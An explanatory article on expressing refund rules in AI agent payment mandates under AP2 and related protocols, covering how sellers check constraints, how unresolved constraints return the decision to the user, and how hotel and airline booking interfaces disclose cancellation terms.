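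AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for version 0.2 defines two constraints on what the agent may buy, a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items with their quantities. The constraints on payment include a maximum amount, a total budget, the allowed payment methods and a range of dates. None of the constraints deals with refunds. The documentation mentions return terms only in a sample purchase of gold sneakers, where "30-day returns" describes the shop's policy, not a condition set by the user.

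A user can still express a simple refund rule with these constraints. If an airline gives its refundable and non-refundable fares different product codes, the user can list only the refundable fare's code as acceptable. This works once the agent has found the flight, but not if the user wants the agent to search later, because nobody knows the codes yet.

A rule like "up to $40 more" is harder to express. The amount constraint compares the total with a fixed figure, while this rule depends on the price of a second fare that isn't part of the purchase.

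Developers can add their own refund constraint. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires any new constraint to have a unique name, a definition of its fields and an exact method for checking it. For the conference flight, the fields could specify a cash refund of at least $390 for any cancellation before departure. The airline's software would compare each field with the fare's terms.

The user's reason for wanting a refund is as sensitive as the agent's estimate of their plans, so it should stay out of the mandate. An airline couldn't check whether a meeting is confirmed anyway. The agent would have to apply any condition that depends on the meeting itself, though the airline then couldn't catch the agent's mistakes.

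A price limit is sensitive too, since a hotel that knew the user would pay $40 more for a refundable booking might charge more than the $20 it charges now. AP2 reduces this risk because the seller commits to a price before it receives the mandate, and the agent has to reveal only the parts needed for the check. A seller could still learn a regular customer's limits over time.

### How the decision can return to the user

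Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a seller must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. It then returns an error called "unresolved_constraint", which can bring the user back to decide. With a new refund constraint, the process might go like this:

1. The user approves an open mandate that requires a cash refund, then leaves the agent to shop.
2. The agent chooses the $390 seat, and the airline signs a record of the item and its price.
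3. The agent signs a closed mandate for this seat and sends it to the airline with the open one.
4. The airline's software doesn't recognise the refund constraint, or can't find the terms it needs to check. It rejects the purchase with the "unresolved_constraint" error.
5. The agent sends the purchase to a trusted screen, which runs on ordinary code and not on a language model. The user can approve this exact purchase, perhaps with a fingerprint, or decline it.

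AP2 allows this last step, the return to the user, but doesn't require it. A different error, "invalid_mandate", means that the mandate doesn't authorise the purchase, so the agent has to look for another offer.

Asking the user is a reasonable response to an unclear fare, but it removes much of the benefit of setting a rule in advance. If few airlines recognise the refund constraint, the user will have to approve nearly every flight. A user who is asleep or on a plane may lose the seat before replying.

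The confirmation screen also has to show the refund terms. In one of AP2's examples, a user sees a table with the name, quantity, price and total for a $150 rabbit, then confirms the purchase. A table with the same fields for a flight would leave out the refund terms.

### What the seller has to disclose

To apply a refund rule, software needs to know whether the seller allows a refund, how much it keeps, when the deadline falls and whether the money comes back as cash or credit. TravelgateX's *CancelPenalty* documents the fields that one hotel booking interface uses. The example values are for a two-night stay at $200 a night:

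| What the rule needs | Field | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| How the hotel measures its penalty | penaltyType | Nights |
| Size of the penalty | value | 1 |
| Currency | currency | USD |
| When the penalty starts | deadline | 6 p.m. on 12 March |
| Whether TravelgateX calculated the deadline | isCalculatedDeadline | true |
| Cash or credit | no field | unknown |

A user who cancels this booking after the deadline loses $200 and gets the other $200 back. TravelgateX calculated the deadline instead of copying it from the seller, so the agent should check the hotel's own terms or cancel well before the deadline. The record doesn't show whether the refund would be in cash, so an agent with a "cash refund" rule needs another source.

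An agent that relies on a single refundable-or-not field can reject good offers. According to Expedia Group's *Constructing cancellation policies*, its hotel interface shows "refundable=false" for every rate that isn't fully refundable at the time of booking. Suppose a third room costs $190 and the hotel keeps $20 if the guest cancels. The field would show "refundable=false", but for the user with an 18.5% overall chance of cancelling, this room costs about $159 on average, less than either the $180 or the $200 room.

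The same interface can mark particular nights as non-refundable, which overrides the other cancellation terms for those nights. If a guest books three nights at $200 each and only New Year's Eve is non-refundable, cancelling early might return $400 of the $600. The agent would have to read both sets of terms to calculate the refund.

Separate cancellation cover can cause a similar problem. Expedia Group's *Cancel for any reason* describes a pilot service that lets travellers add cover to an eligible non-refundable room and get the full hotel price back if they cancel. The room is still non-refundable, so a rule based only on the rate would exclude it. If cover for the $180 room cost a non-refundable $12, the room and cover together would still cost the user less on average than the $200 room.

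An agent may also see more detail later in a booking. According to *Cancellation policies*, a page in Booking.com's developer documentation, a search returns the type of policy and, where supported, the deadline for free cancellation. The full schedule of fees appears when the agent previews the order. The agent can use the search results to narrow the choice, but it should check the booking against its rule again at the preview, before it pays.

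### Missing terms and free text

Some interfaces make the important fields optional. Travel Curious has separate optional fields for whether a customer can cancel and whether they can get a refund. The two differ because a customer may be free to cancel but get nothing back. There is also a field for a written policy, and if a seller fills in only that one, the agent has to interpret a sentence such as "free cancellation up to 48 hours before, refunds issued as vouchers".

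A language model can probably read that sentence correctly, but AP2 requires sellers and payment companies to run their checks in ordinary code, without a model. A refund constraint would therefore remain unresolved if the terms existed only as free text. When the agent relies on its own reading, it should show the user the original wording and treat anything ambiguous as missing.

New standards may make refund terms easier to find. The Universal Commerce Protocol, or UCP, covers the wider process of buying through an agent and can use AP2 for the payment. In the August 2026 version, UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* lets a seller include refund policies in the checkout record. The seller's signature covers them, which would give the user evidence in a dispute. But including them is optional, and a seller can link to its terms instead.

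Hotels are only beginning to adopt the protocol. In August 2026 its organisers set up a lodging council whose members include Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reported at the time that the lodging specification had no release timeline. Google's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* on the lodging standard describes a first part that covers booking. Google plans to show each hotel's own terms, which the guest must accept during booking. That works when the guest is present, but an agent booking alone would still need terms it could check against a rule.

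When a term is missing, the agent should first look for it on the seller's policy page. If it still can't establish a fare's refund terms, it shouldn't pay extra for that fare. But if it assumes that a cheap fare with unclear terms leaves no credit, it could overpay for a refundable one. For the $300 and $390 seats, a credit worth $200 raises the break-even chance of cancelling from 23% to 47%. If the user's chance is 10% or 60%, the right choice is the same with or without the credit. At 35%, the agent should find out whether there is a credit or ask the user before it pays.
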